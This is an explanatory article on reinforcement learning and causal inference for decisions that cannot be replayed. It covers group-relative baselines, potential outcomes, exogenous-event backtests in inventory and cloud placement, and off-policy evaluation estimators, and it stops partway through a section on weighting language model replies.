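# Learning from one-shot real-world decisions that cannot be reset or replayed

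## What does a learner lose when a decision cannot be repeated?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and scoring the results. Much of it depends on replay, which here means returning to the same starting state to try a different action and compare the results. (In machine learning, "replay" can also mean rereading stored experience.) Many decisions can't be replayed. A judge rules once on a given case, and a company launches a given product once, after which potential customers know about it. Anyone who wants to learn from such a decision sees one result and never sees what the other choice would have brought.

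Feng (2026), in *Learning on the job*, gives the example of a customer-support chat handled by an AI agent. The business has a record of what the agent wrote and how the customer answered, but nobody can go back, have the agent write something else, and find out whether the customer would have been happier. If the same agent is fixing a bug in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that the trainers control, they can restore the files and run it again as often as they like, even in parallel.

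Resetting even a sandboxed agent requires restoring more than the transcript. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on recovering training runs after failures, divides the agent's state into three parts: the logged text, the file system and the machine's runtime state. Engineers can save and restore all three. In a support chat, they can restore the text and perhaps the company's database, but not the customer's state of mind before reading the first reply. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train a coding model at the software company Cursor, similarly found in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

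### Several attempts from one state

A policy is a rule, such as a trained model, that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The reward is the number that scores the result. A reward means little on its own, because trainers learn much more from a success on a task the model nearly always fails than from one on a task it nearly always gets right. They therefore calculate the advantage, which is the reward an action received minus a baseline, the reward they expect from that situation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

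Group-relative training runs the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Feng described as the main reinforcement learning method used at Applied Compute.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at one bug and only the second passes the tests. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO then usually divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.5, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. This requires no estimate of how hard the bug was, because all four attempts faced the same bug. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a GRPO advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with others from the same prompt, which is why GRPO samples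 so many answers per prompt.

With a single attempt, the group average equals the reward, so the advantage is zero whether the attempt succeeded or failed, and the model learns nothing from it. Chats with four different customers can't serve as a group either, because the customers themselves affect the outcome. If only one customer left satisfied, and that customer is easy to please, the advantage of +0.75 credits the agent's wording for a result that came from the customer's temperament. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that live settings often supply only one attempt per prompt, and they train a separate model to predict the baseline.

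### Two potential outcomes, one of them observed

Statisticians ran into this obstacle long before anyone had agents to train. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, set out to specify what randomization contributes to estimating the effect of a treatment, and the framework that grew out of that work starts from potential outcomes. For one unit (a person, a firm, a classroom) and two possible actions, there are two potential outcomes: the result if the unit gets the treatment and the result if it does not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes them Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) for a unit u, and defines the causal effect on that unit as the difference

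Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

When a decision cannot be repeated, the learner sees the outcome of the action taken but not the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened in the same case under a different action. Holland called the impossibility of observing both the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

The textbook chapter *Causality*, by Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin, gives the example of a person who takes an aspirin for a headache and finds it gone an hour later. The aspirin may have cured the headache, which would be a positive causal effect, or the headache would have gone anyway, which would mean no effect. The observation fits both explanations. Skipping the aspirin next time would not show which is right, because Imbens and Rubin treat the same person at a different time as a different unit. The next headache may be milder, or the person may have become less sensitive to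 the drug.

Holland argues that even with a light switch, we know what the room looks like with the switch on and with it off only if we make two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when we try the switch. Causal transience means that an earlier try leaves no trace that changes a later one. Both assumptions are plausible for a light switch, but neither is plausible for another of Holland's examples, a fourth grader who has spent a year in a new arithmetic program, because nobody can make the child unlearn that year and then teach the material again the standard way.

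A sandbox makes Holland's assumptions true. Restoring the files removes the effects of the last attempt, and freezing the software keeps the response from changing over time. A customer who has just read an unhelpful reply is more like the fourth grader, because the effects of reading it can't be reset.

Holland also describes a way around the problem that needs no reset, which is to give the treatment to some units, withhold it from others, and compare the average outcomes. If treatment is assigned at random, the difference estimates the average effect over the whole population. It doesn't show the effect on any single unit, and Holland warns that when effects vary a great deal between units, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, however carefully it is estimated.

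### Unique, irreversible, unseen

People may call a decision "one-shot" because the situation is unique, the action is irreversible, or the outcome of the alternative is unseen. These conditions can occur separately, and each harms learning in a different way.

After any decision, a learner can't see what would have happened if it had chosen differently. This is true even when an agent attempts a bug fix once in a sandbox, but there the loss is small because the agent can run the task again with a different fix and closely approximate the outcome it missed.

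Irreversibility means only that an action cannot be undone. A company cannot unsend an email offering a discount. But if it sends ten thousand such emails a year, it will face nearly the same situation tomorrow, and it can make the offer to some customers and not to others. It can therefore use Holland's comparison of averages even though it cannot replay any individual case. An irreversible action also doesn't always leave the alternative unknown. Someone who sells a few shares cannot take back the sale, but can see from the next day's prices what holding them would have brought.

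A unique situation may still be reversible. A village's only bakery has few comparable bakeries to learn from when it tries opening on Sundays, but it can go back to closing on Sundays next month. Whether that counts as a replay again depends on Holland's assumptions, here that trade isn't seasonal and that customers haven't got into the habit of coming on Sundays. A startup launching its only product has few precedents and also can't undo the launch, because people will remember it.

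A learner that cannot repeat a decision also loses the chance to repair a bad first action, so that action has to be good. Training over many turns may not teach an agent to get it right. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of agents doing tool use, interactive coding, planning and terminal work, reports that the gains from reinforcement learning can shrink when the agent is allowed few interactions, and that the quality of single actions does not consistently improve. Plausibly, part of what these agents learn is how to recover from a poor move, which is useful in a sandbox but helps little when the mistake, such as sending the wrong refund, cannot be undone.

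### What replay buys

Some of the value of replay has been proved mathematically. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) studied learners that can return to any state they have already visited. They proved that such learners can learn to solve a broad class of problems in a manageable number of episodes, under weaker assumptions than existing methods need when every episode must start afresh. The learner needs resets only during training, and the finished policy runs without them.

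The mechanism is easy to state. A learner predicts how well things will go from some state and checks the prediction against what happens next. If it sees only one continuation, the squared miss mixes up two things, since on average

squared miss = (error of the prediction)² + variance of what happens next.

A perfect prediction followed by bad luck can look just like a poor prediction. If the learner could take the same action from the same state several times, it could average out the luck and measure the error in its prediction.

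Luck also gets into the comparison between attempts. Two attempts at the same task can differ because the model acted differently, or because a server went down during one of them. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, separates the two. Call the environment's chance events in one attempt its schedule: which tool calls fail, which readings are out of date, whether the grader makes a mistake. For a fixed task the variance of the reward R splits as

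Var(R) = σ²_env + σ²_pol.

σ²_env is the variance of the average reward across schedules, and σ²_pol is the average variance in reward within a fixed schedule. The luck share is σ²_env divided by the total variance, which gives the fraction of the variation in rewards that chance events in the environment explain. Sakib points out that the rest is not pure skill, because the same fault may make one attempt fail but not another, depending on what the model does.

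An experimenter who controls the sandbox can give all attempts in a group the same schedule. Sakib does this by tying each random draw to an event, such as the second try at reading a particular order, so two attempts that reach the same event by different routes still meet the same fault. The difference in reward between two attempts then has variance 2σ²_pol, instead of 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) with separate schedules. With a luck share of 0.35, the variance falls by 35%. Matching that precision with separate schedules would take 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.54, times as many comparisons.

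Reducing the variance of reward differences does not necessarily speed up training. Training uses the gradient, the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters, and the gradient's variance depends on more than the rewards. Sakib gives a small counterexample. A model chooses between a right and a wrong answer with equal probability, eight times per group, and the grader wrongly fails a right answer 10% of the time. Sharing the grader's mistakes across the group cuts the variance of reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450 but more than doubles the variance of the gradient, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. This happens because a shared mistake wipes out the signal from the whole group, whereas separate mistakes partly cancel.

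For this kind of grader error Sakib derives the exact condition. Let g be the gradient that a group of G attempts would produce with a perfect grader, let r_i be 1 if attempt i truly succeeded and 0 otherwise, and let S_i be the direction in which attempt i pushes the parameters, with S̄ the group's average direction. Sharing lowers the gradient variance exactly when

E‖g‖² < (1/G²) · E Σ r_i ‖S_i − S̄‖².

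Roughly, sharing helps when the true signal is small compared with the spread among the successful attempts. The clearest case is a group of eight correct answers, where there is no difference in correctness to detect. If the grader errs separately on each answer 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that it will give the eight answers different scores. If it fails one of them, that correct answer gets a normalized advantage of −2.47.

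Sakib then tested shared schedules on a small language model agent with 2 billion parameters. It worked in a simulated back office, using thirteen tools to change addresses, cancel orders and issue refunds. In one condition, each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, and about three quarters of episodes had at least one. Each design had three training runs, with eight attempts per task and 19,200 training episodes per run. The luck share at the start was between 0.33 and 0.38. At the end, agents trained with shared schedules succeeded on 66.8% of test tasks under faults, compared with 61.8% for those trained with separate schedules, an average gain of 5.1 points before rounding. The gains in the three pairs of runs were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points.

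Sakib had registered a different criterion, based on success over the whole course of training. It required an average improvement of at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with every pair of runs positive. The average was 0.037, but one pair came out at −0.002, so the criterion failed. In a separate condition with grader errors and no tool faults, the improvement was 0.003, and that criterion failed too. However, shared schedules lowered the variance of the basic gradient estimate at all eight checkpoints Sakib examined, by 40 to 63% under tool faults and 21 to 30% under grader errors. So the statistical mechanism seems real in this agent, but the evidence that it improves learning comes from three pairs of runs in one synthetic office. Sakib had also tuned the faults to make luck matter; in an early version of the environment, the luck share was only 0.03.

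Sharing a schedule also has a drawback, because the learner gains nothing from a group whose rewards are all identical. Under tool faults, a little over half the groups with a shared schedule had identical rewards, compared with about 13% of the groups with separate schedules.

Besides making learning noisier, random faults can also change what a model learns. Feng described a training run in which network trouble made about 10% of tool calls fail. The model's responses grew steadily shorter, though nothing in the reward penalized length. According to Feng, this happened because each extra step was another chance to hit a failure and receive a reward of zero.

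None of these methods is available for a customer chat. The business cannot compare two replies under the same luck, or measure how much luck affected the result. Sakib measured the share due to luck by running each of 16 tasks eight times under each of eight schedules, for 64 attempts per task. A chat happens once and yields one reward, so the business cannot tell whether a low reward came from a clumsy reply or from a customer having a bad day.

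A large number of interactions can make up for some of this loss. Jackson and colleagues train Cursor's model on the reactions of real users, whom they cannot reset, and release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of interaction, and they say the signal is noisy and requires large batches. In a test that compared versions on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A court deciding a novel case has no comparable volume of data to learn from.

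### A hundred renewals

Suppose an agent handles renewals for a subscription business. It offers each of 100 customers a discount with probability 0.8, regardless of who the customer is. The reward is 1 if the customer renews and 0 if not, with no deduction for the discount.

| | Customers | Renewed | Left | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount offered | 80 | 56 | 24 | 70% |
| No discount offered | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

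Of the hundred customers, 66 renew, so the average reward is 0.66. With that average as the baseline, the offer gets an advantage of +0.34 from a customer who took the discount and renewed. But the baseline averages over a hundred different people, whereas group-relative training would average over a hundred attempts with the same person, and this customer might have renewed without the discount.

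A random draw decided who got the offer, so Holland's comparison of averages applies. The difference in renewal rates, 20 percentage points, is a fair but rough estimate of the offer's average effect. Its standard error is about 12 points because the smaller group has only 20 customers.

Each customer has two potential outcomes, one with the discount and one without, so there are 200 potential outcomes, and the business has observed 100 of them. If the agent had offered the discount to everyone, the first 80 customers would still have produced 56 renewals, provided customers do not influence one another, but the total would depend on 20 outcomes that never happened. If it had offered the discount to no one, the total would depend on 80 such outcomes.

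## When can the outcome of the other choice be calculated?

Sometimes a learner can use arithmetic to work out the outcome of a choice it didn't make. Suppose a kiosk buys sandwiches each morning at £2, sells them at £5 and throws away the leftovers. One day it orders 30 sandwiches, and 22 customers want one, so it earns 22 × 5 − 30 × 2 = £50. From that one day, the owner can calculate what any other order would have earned. Ordering 20 would have earned £60, ordering 22 would have earned £66, and ordering 40 would have earned only £30.

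The calculation works because the number of hungry customers is an exogenous event, meaning it affects the result but isn't affected by the action. The owner also has a record of that number and knows how to calculate profit from the order and the number of customers. Without the record, the calculation fails. If the owner had ordered only 20 sandwiches, the till would show 20 sales whether 22 people or 50 had wanted one.

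### Known rules, unknown events

Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, give a formal model of such problems. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning.) At step t the learner sees the state of its own system, x_t, such as the stock on the shelf, along with all earlier exogenous events. Call these together s_t. The learner picks an action a_t, and then the next exogenous event ξ_t occurs, such as the day's demand. The result follows from two fixed rules:

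x_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ_t), reward = r(s_t, a_t, ξ_t).

The learner knows f and r. It doesn't know how likely the various events are, but its actions don't change those probabilities. The value of a policy π is then an average over possible sequences of events:

V(π) = E_ξ[V(π, ξ)],

where V(π, ξ) is the total reward π would collect if the sequence ξ occurred. For any recorded sequence, the learner can compute V(π, ξ) for any policy, even one that nobody has ever used. This is a backtest: running recorded events through known rules under a policy that was not in force at the time.

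Reinforcement learning normally requires exploration, which means trying actions that look poor in case they are better than they look. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that exploration is unnecessary when only the exogenous events are uncertain. In their simplest case, a learner chooses among A actions each round, then calculates what every one of them would have earned, and always picks the action with the best average so far. In round k its expected loss compared with the best action is at most

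σ √(2 ln A / (k − 1)),

where σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The number of actions matters only through its logarithm, so going from 10 actions to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of about 1.7. For longer chains of decisions, their limit grows with the number of possible exogenous states but not with the number of actions or system states. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, proved for a similar class of problems that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on exogenous states.

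### The route that wins most often

Even when we know every outcome, we still have to decide how to learn from them. Sinclair and colleagues describe a sailor who must choose between two routes before knowing the wind direction. The table shows the average length of the trip.

| Wind | Probability | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

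Route 1 is the better choice in hindsight on 51% of days, but it is only 1 shorter on those days and 99 longer on the rest. A policy can therefore do badly if it is trained to copy labels that record only which choice turned out best each day, a method researchers call behavior cloning. A policy that must settle on one route would learn to take route 1 every day and average 74.5, compared with 26.5 for route 2. A policy that picks at random in the same proportions as the labels would average 0.51 × 74.5 + 0.49 × 26.5, or about 51, which is still nearly twice as long as always taking route 2. More data would not help, because the labels don't include how much better the best choice was.

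The remedy is to average the calculated results for each route before choosing between them. Sinclair and colleagues add that comparing both routes on the same day reduces noise, because a bad day for one is typically bad for the other. Giving several attempts the same chance events in a sandbox works the same way. This noise reduction doesn't occur with the averages in their own table, where the wind that slows one route speeds up the other. There, calculating both routes for 100 days estimates the difference exactly as precisely as sailing each route on 50 days, but it spares the sailor 50 slow trips.

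### Hindsight learning

With a long chain of decisions, the value of an action now depends on what the learner does later. Hindsight learning, the method that Sinclair and colleagues propose, uses a planner that knows the future. Training begins by drawing a recorded sequence of events and running the current policy through it to see which states it reaches. In each of those states the planner labels every possible action with

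Q†(s, a, ξ) = reward now + the most anyone could still earn, knowing all remaining events.

The training program then adjusts the policy to favor actions whose labels are high on average across the recorded sequences, and repeats the process. The policy uses only past data, so it can make real decisions without the planner after training.

In the sailing example, no decisions remain after the route is chosen, so the labels average 74.5 and 26.5 and the learner correctly picks route 2. When there are later decisions, the labels can be too optimistic, because the planner makes those decisions with knowledge that the policy won't have. Sinclair and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who may accept one of three items and must accept or reject each one before seeing its value. The first item's value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the other two values are each drawn uniformly from 0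 to 0.9. Accepting the first item earns 0.5 on average and waiting earns 0.45, so the learner should accept it. But after waiting, a planner who knows the values would take the better of the last two items, which is worth 0.6 on average. The labels therefore favor waiting, and a policy trained on them earns 0.45 on average.

What matters is whether the planner overrates the wrong action by more than it overrates the right one. Sinclair and colleagues call this difference the hindsight bias:

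hindsight bias = (overestimate of the action the labels favor) − (overestimate of the best action).

Here it is (0.6 − 0.45) − (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.15. They prove that the policy that follows the average labels loses no more than the sum of the hindsight biases in the states it passes through. In this case it loses 0.05. If the learner plays the same game repeatedly, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of games, and extra data doesn't reduce it.

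The bias hardly matters in some other problems, such as packing items of random size into as few bins as possible as they arrive. The expected loss stays below a constant however many items arrive. In simulations, the choice favored by the labels differed from the best choice at some point in 6.8% of problems with 5 items and in only 0.3% of problems with 100 items.

### Virtual machines

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are shares of a physical computer that behave like separate computers. The company must place each requested virtual machine on a physical one, and packing them well lets it leave other physical machines idle. Placement has little effect on what customers request next, so the requests are close to exogenous.

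Sinclair and colleagues compared hindsight learning with Best Fit, a widely used rule that picks the machine with the least room to spare, in a simplified test with 80 physical machines and recorded requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The better of their two versions of hindsight learning kept an average of 4.33 fewer machines running than Best Fit, a saving of about 5%. Perfect foresight would have kept 4.96 fewer running. Three standard reinforcement learning methods all did slightly worse than Best Fit, though they trained on the same recorded requests.

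The simplified test gave the policy each virtual machine's running time in advance. A harder test withheld that information and used 44 days of requests from five real clusters. The saving over the rule in use shrank to between 0.1% and 0.7%, and was statistically significant in three of the five clusters. Even that could be worth a lot of money, since the paper cites an estimate that using 1% less would save a worldwide cloud service about $100 million a year.

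Both tests were backtests, in which the simulator sends the same requests whatever the policy does. They show that hindsight learning finds better policies than competing methods if requests are exogenous, but they can't test that assumption.

### Warehouses

Research on inventory has included the test that the cloud research lacks. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for ordering stock at Amazon on 104 weeks of records covering 80,000 products. They assumed that the policy's orders would not affect demand, prices or delivery times. Simple formulas link orders to stock and cash, so the training program could compute directly how a small change to the policy would have changed past profits.

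They first had to deal with the kiosk owner's problem, that sales records don't show demand once the shelf is empty. Amazon can still see people looking at the product's page, so the team estimated

demand = sales while in stock + (purchases per page view) × (page views while out of stock).

If 5% of views normally lead to a purchase and 60 people looked while the product was unavailable, the estimate adds three lost sales. The quality of these estimates limits what a backtest can achieve. Suppose a company compares M policies on N independent products over T weeks, and weekly rewards span a range R. Madeka and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's calculated value is at most

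T R (ε + √(ln(2M/δ) / (2N))),

where ε is the average error in the estimated distribution of the missing data. Adding products shrinks the second term but leaves ε where it was.

On 19 later weeks of records, the new policy earned 79% of what perfect foresight would have earned. The newsvendor rule, a classical formula that balances the cost of ordering too much against the cost of ordering too little, earned 65%, so the new policy did about 21% better. However, a simple adjustment to the classical rule reached 74% without any learning. The simulator assumed that suppliers always deliver the full order. According to the paper, this kind of gap between the simulator and reality could reverse a ranking, since a policy that always buys too much may do well when deliveries fall short.

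They then ran a 26-week live trial, randomly assigning 10,000 products either to the new policy or to the newsvendor rule then in production. Compared with that rule, the new policy reduced inventory by about 12%, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. It did better even though customers and suppliers could react in ways the simulator had left out.

Retailers have since extended the method. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) applied Amazon's approach to perishable goods and to products with two suppliers. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that, since October 2025, a policy trained by running past demand through a simulator has managed every product Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site. When a product sold out during the day, they extrapolated its demand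 from when it ran out. They take the policy's success in use as a sign that these estimates were sound, though a policy can do well even if some of its training data are inaccurate.

Calculating outcomes can make group-relative training possible again, even for decisions that a business makes only once. *ORPR* (2025), a paper on stock ordering at the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes a model that proposes several order quantities for the same product in the same situation. A simulator calculates how each quantity would affect inventory and lost sales, so the model can learn from all the proposals although the retailer places only one order. The baseline for each proposal is the average reward of the others.

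### When the action moves the world

A backtest holds the recorded events fixed whatever the policy does. This is harmless for someone trading a few shares. But suppose a fund wants to know what it would have gained by buying a share that went from $20 on Monday to $21 on Friday. According to a backtest, buying 1,000 shares on Monday would have gained $1,000, and buying a million would have gained $1 million. But the recorded prices come from a week in which the fund didn't trade, and buying a million shares may well push up the price. If the price climbs steadily from $20 to $22 while the fund is buying, the fund pays $21 on average and has gained nothing at Friday's recorded price. Selling the shares will then push the price back down.

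Training makes this error worse because the calculated profit grows in proportion to trade size, which pushes the learner toward the largest trades, where the calculation is least reliable.

Competitors' reactions cause a similar problem. A shop can calculate what a lower price would have earned last month if its rivals had left their prices alone, but the rivals might have matched the cut. Madeka and colleagues could treat prices as exogenous because their policy chose only how much to order, and prices largely followed those of competitors. A policy that set prices could not make that assumption when using the same records.

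Even stock orders can affect demand, because a customer who finds one brand of milk sold out may buy another. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) examines how such switching and limits on shared warehouse space can bias both live experiments and backtests. If a policy lets some products run out, products in the comparison group may sell more. Amazon's trial assigned policies product by product, so its results may have some of this bias.

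Few events are perfectly exogenous, so it matters how strongly the action affects them. Sinclair and colleagues describe the independence of cloud requests as a first-order approximation, and they leave problems where actions have a limited effect on outside events to future work. A small live trial is the most direct way to check for such effects. If a policy's backtested advantage disappears in use, the policy has probably affected something the simulator held fixed.

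Even if a business recorded every outside event, including rival offers and the state of the economy, it still wouldn't know whether a customer who cancelled a subscription would have renewed at a discount, because it has no rule for calculating how a customer responds to an offer.

A customer's two potential outcomes exist before the agent acts, and the offer doesn't change them, so the pair is, strictly speaking, an exogenous event. Sinclair and colleagues prove that any ordinary decision process can be rewritten so that all its uncertainty comes from exogenous events, but they point out that the two versions still assume different data. The kiosk's record of 22 hungry customers is enough to score any order, whereas the record of a renewal contains only one of the customer's two outcomes.

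When the rule is unknown, a learner has to explore. Liang and colleagues prove that for any learner that always takes the action that looks best, there is a problem of this kind on which its losses grow in proportion to the number of decisions. For example, a business might believe that 60% of customers would renew without a discount. It offers everyone the discount, sees 70% renew, and keeps offering it. If 80% would in fact renew without the discount, the business loses ten renewals per hundred customers indefinitely and can't discover the mistake from its records. The agent in the earlier example avoided this mistake by withholding the discount from a random fifth of its customers.

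## What can logged decisions say about a different policy?

In the renewals example, the agent randomly offered a discount to 80 of 100 customers. Suppose the business wants to know how many customers would renew if it never offered a discount. It could stop the offers and count renewals among the next hundred customers, or use the hundred records it already has. Researchers call the second approach off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another.

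Each record contains what the agent knew about the customer, what it did and the reward. A good record also contains the propensity, the probability with which the policy that produced the data chose the recorded action. Here the propensity is 0.8 for an offer and 0.2 for no offer.

### Three estimators

The log contains n cases. In case k, the situation is x_k, the action is a_k and the reward is r_k. The old policy takes action a in situation x with probability μ(a|x), and the new policy would take it with probability π(a|x).

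One approach is to fit a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward from the situation and the action, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take:

V_model = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_a π(a|x_k) r̂(x_k, a).

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) calls this the direct method. The method's estimates are only as accurate as the model, which may have learned mostly from situations and actions that matter little for the new policy's performance.

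Inverse-propensity weighting needs no model of the reward. It uses only the rewards in the log, and gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did:

V_weighted = (1/n) Σ_k [π(a_k|x_k) / μ(a_k|x_k)] r_k.

For "never offer a discount", each customer who got no offer has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and everyone else has a weight of 0. Only 20 of the 100 customers got no offer, and 10 of them renewed, so the estimate is 10 × 5 / 100 = 0.5. For "always offer a discount", the other 80 customers each have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and 56 of them renewed, so the estimate is 56 × 1.25 / 100 = 0.7. The business could use the same log to evaluate any other rule based on what it recorded, such as offering discounts only to first-year customers.

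The weights work because the old propensities cancel. If r(x, a) is the true average reward of action a in situation x, the average weighted reward in that situation is

Σ_a μ(a|x) × [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r(x, a) = Σ_a π(a|x) r(x, a),

which is what the new policy would earn. For this to hold, the propensities must be correct. There must also be overlap, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action under evaluation. And there must be no confounding, the distortion that arises when something unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome.

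The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted data to correct them:

V_DR = (1/n) Σ_k { Σ_a π(a|x_k) r̂(x_k, a) + [π(a_k|x_k) / μ(a_k|x_k)] (r_k − r̂(x_k, a_k)) }.

Suppose the true renewal rate without a discount is 50%, but the model predicts 60%. Of the 20 customers who received no offer, ten renewed, which is 0.4 above the prediction for each, and ten left, which is 0.6 below it for each. The correction is 5 × (10 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.6) / 100 = −0.1, which lowers the estimate from 0.6 to the true value of 0.5. The table shows what happens if the business also records the propensity incorrectly, as 0.25.

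| | Fitted model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and propensity right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Propensity wrong | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Dudík and colleagues prove that, in general, the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average of Δ × δ, where Δ is the model's error and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one. Here the bias is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

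The correction can also make the estimate more precise. With 100 records, the weighted estimate for "never offer" has a standard error of 15 percentage points, partly because the number of customers without an offer varies from sample to sample. The doubly robust estimate, with a good model, reduces this to 11 points, while trying the policy on 100 customers would give a standard error of 5 points.

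Dudík, Langford and Li tested all three estimators on nine public classification datasets. They knew the right answer for every item but gave the estimators the result of only one randomly chosen label per item. Over 500 repetitions, weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The fitted model was much more biased.

### What the log may lack

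If the old agent had offered everyone a discount, the weighted estimate for "never offer" would be zero no matter how many customers would stay without one. The error is easier to miss when the log lacks only some of the new policy's actions. If the new policy would withhold the discount from a random half of customers, the weighted estimate is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which would be correct only if every customer without a discount left. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that, in general, the bias equals the new policy's expected reward from the actions missing from the log.

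A fitted model can estimate the outcome of an action that nobody has tried, but the log can't show whether the estimate is accurate. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained on the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, but there were no records of similar patients going untreated to show that minimal treatment was worse.

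Medical records also lack propensities, since doctors record the dose they gave but not the probability that they would have given another. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) had to estimate these probabilities from what doctors did with similar patients, and they note that there is no widely accepted standard for judging such estimates. A software agent that draws its actions at random can save the probabilities as it acts. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call this "perfect logging" in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*.

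Confounding is harder to deal with. Suppose human staff handle the renewals, and they offer discounts mainly to customers who sound annoyed.

| | Offered | Renewed | Not offered | Renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyed | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Content | 10 | 9 (90%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| All | 50 | 33 (66%) | 50 | 36 (72%) |

The discount helps both kinds of customer, yet overall, customers who got it renewed less often. If the staff recorded each customer's mood, weighting by propensity would give the correct estimates: (4/0.2 + 32/0.8) / 100 = 0.60 for "never offer" and (24/0.8 + 9/0.2) / 100 = 0.75 for "always offer". Without the moods, the propensity looks like 0.5 for everyone, and the estimates become 0.72 for "never offer" and 0.66 for "always offer". The business would then conclude that it should stop offering discounts.

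A million more records would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. The doubly robust estimator wouldn't help either, because neither its model nor its propensities would include mood. The effect of the discount is unidentified, which means the data and the stated assumptions don't determine it, although worst-case bounds are sometimes possible. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical check can confirm that a log contains every confounder. Someone who knows how people made the decisions has to argue that it does.

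The same thing happens with language models. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that sends harder questions to a larger model. Simply comparing the logged results may then make the larger model look worse.

### Weights that multiply

A support chat with ten replies involves ten decisions, so its weight is the product of ten ratios. Suppose the new policy always picks one particular reply at each turn, and the old policy had a 50% chance of picking the same one. Only one chat in 1,024 would match at every turn, and that chat would get a weight of 1,024.

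In the sepsis study, the test data covered 3,855 patients, with a treatment decision every four hours. On average, only 25 patients had received exactly the treatments the learned policy would have chosen. Those patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. One version of the weighted estimator ranked "never treat anyone" above every other policy, because the only patients who matched it had needed no treatment and were at lower risk to begin with.

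Counting the nonzero weights is a crude check, since a few large weights can still dominate. Sun and Tang use the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_k)² / Σ w_k²,

where w_k is the weight of case k. If all the nonzero weights are equal, as in the renewals example, this is just the number of cases that count: (20 × 5)² / (20 × 5²) = 20. In their own sepsis data, with roughly 2,750 hospital stays in the test set, the effective sample size was 306 when the policy made a decision every eight hours. It fell to 162 with four-hour steps, 81 with two-hour steps and 48 with one-hour steps.

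Choosing among many candidate policies adds another danger. On Sun and Tang's validation data, the policies with the smallest effective sample sizes had estimated scores close to 100, the score if every patient survived. The estimates fell as the effective sample size grew. Picking the highest estimate would therefore tend to select a policy with very little evidence behind it, so Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size.

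### Free text

A single reply from a language model raises the same difficulty as a long chain of decisions. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the reply is the product of the token probabilities. If a new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the reply's weight is 0.95^200, or about 1/28,500, compared with about 17,300 if each probability is 5% higher.

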